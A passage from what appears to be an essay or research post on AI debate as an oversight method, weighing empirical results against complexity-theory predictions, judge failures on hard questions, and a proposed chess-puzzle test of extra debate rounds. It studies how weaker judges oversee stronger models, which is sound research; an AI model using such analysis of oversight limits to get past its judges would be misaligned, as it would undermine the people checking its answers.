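The other reading is that current tasks are too shallow for extra rounds to matter. This fits the programming and arithmetic results well, and may also fit the competition mathematics results, where Kenton and colleagues identify a further mismatch with the theory. Their judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and finding an error in her reasoning doesn't settle that, because her answer could still be right. The judge might then have to solve the problem alone, so the debate couldn't reduce the dispute to one easily checked step.

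But the tasks being shallow doesn't explain why replies lowered accuracy on the hardest questions. If extra information never made the judge less accurate, the judge would have scored at least as well with replies as with separate arguments. The drop is therefore a failure of the judge, which counts against premise (B) as much as premise (D). These questions were also hard mainly because they required specialist knowledge, which doesn't make them deep in the sense that matters for PSPACE.

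If the second reading is right, the ranking still gives no reason to prefer a long debate to a single critique on tasks like these, so it is of little use for choosing a protocol today. Many future tasks could be shallow too. In a dispute over company records, one side might allege that a payment was illegal, the other might cite an exemption, and the first might reply that the exemption had expired. That exchange takes three moves however many pages of records there are.

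Chess puzzles would test extra rounds more fairly, because experimenters can choose how many moves it takes to force checkmate. The judge could be a model that knows the rules but can't search ahead. If its accuracy rose with the number of rounds until the debate was long enough to reach checkmate, and then levelled off, that would directly support the first prediction.

The other two predictions are much harder to test. Debate already covers puzzles like these, so the theory predicts that amplification, market making and cross-examination will only match it. They have a theoretical advantage only on questions beyond PSPACE, where optimal play would require far more computation than any real system has.
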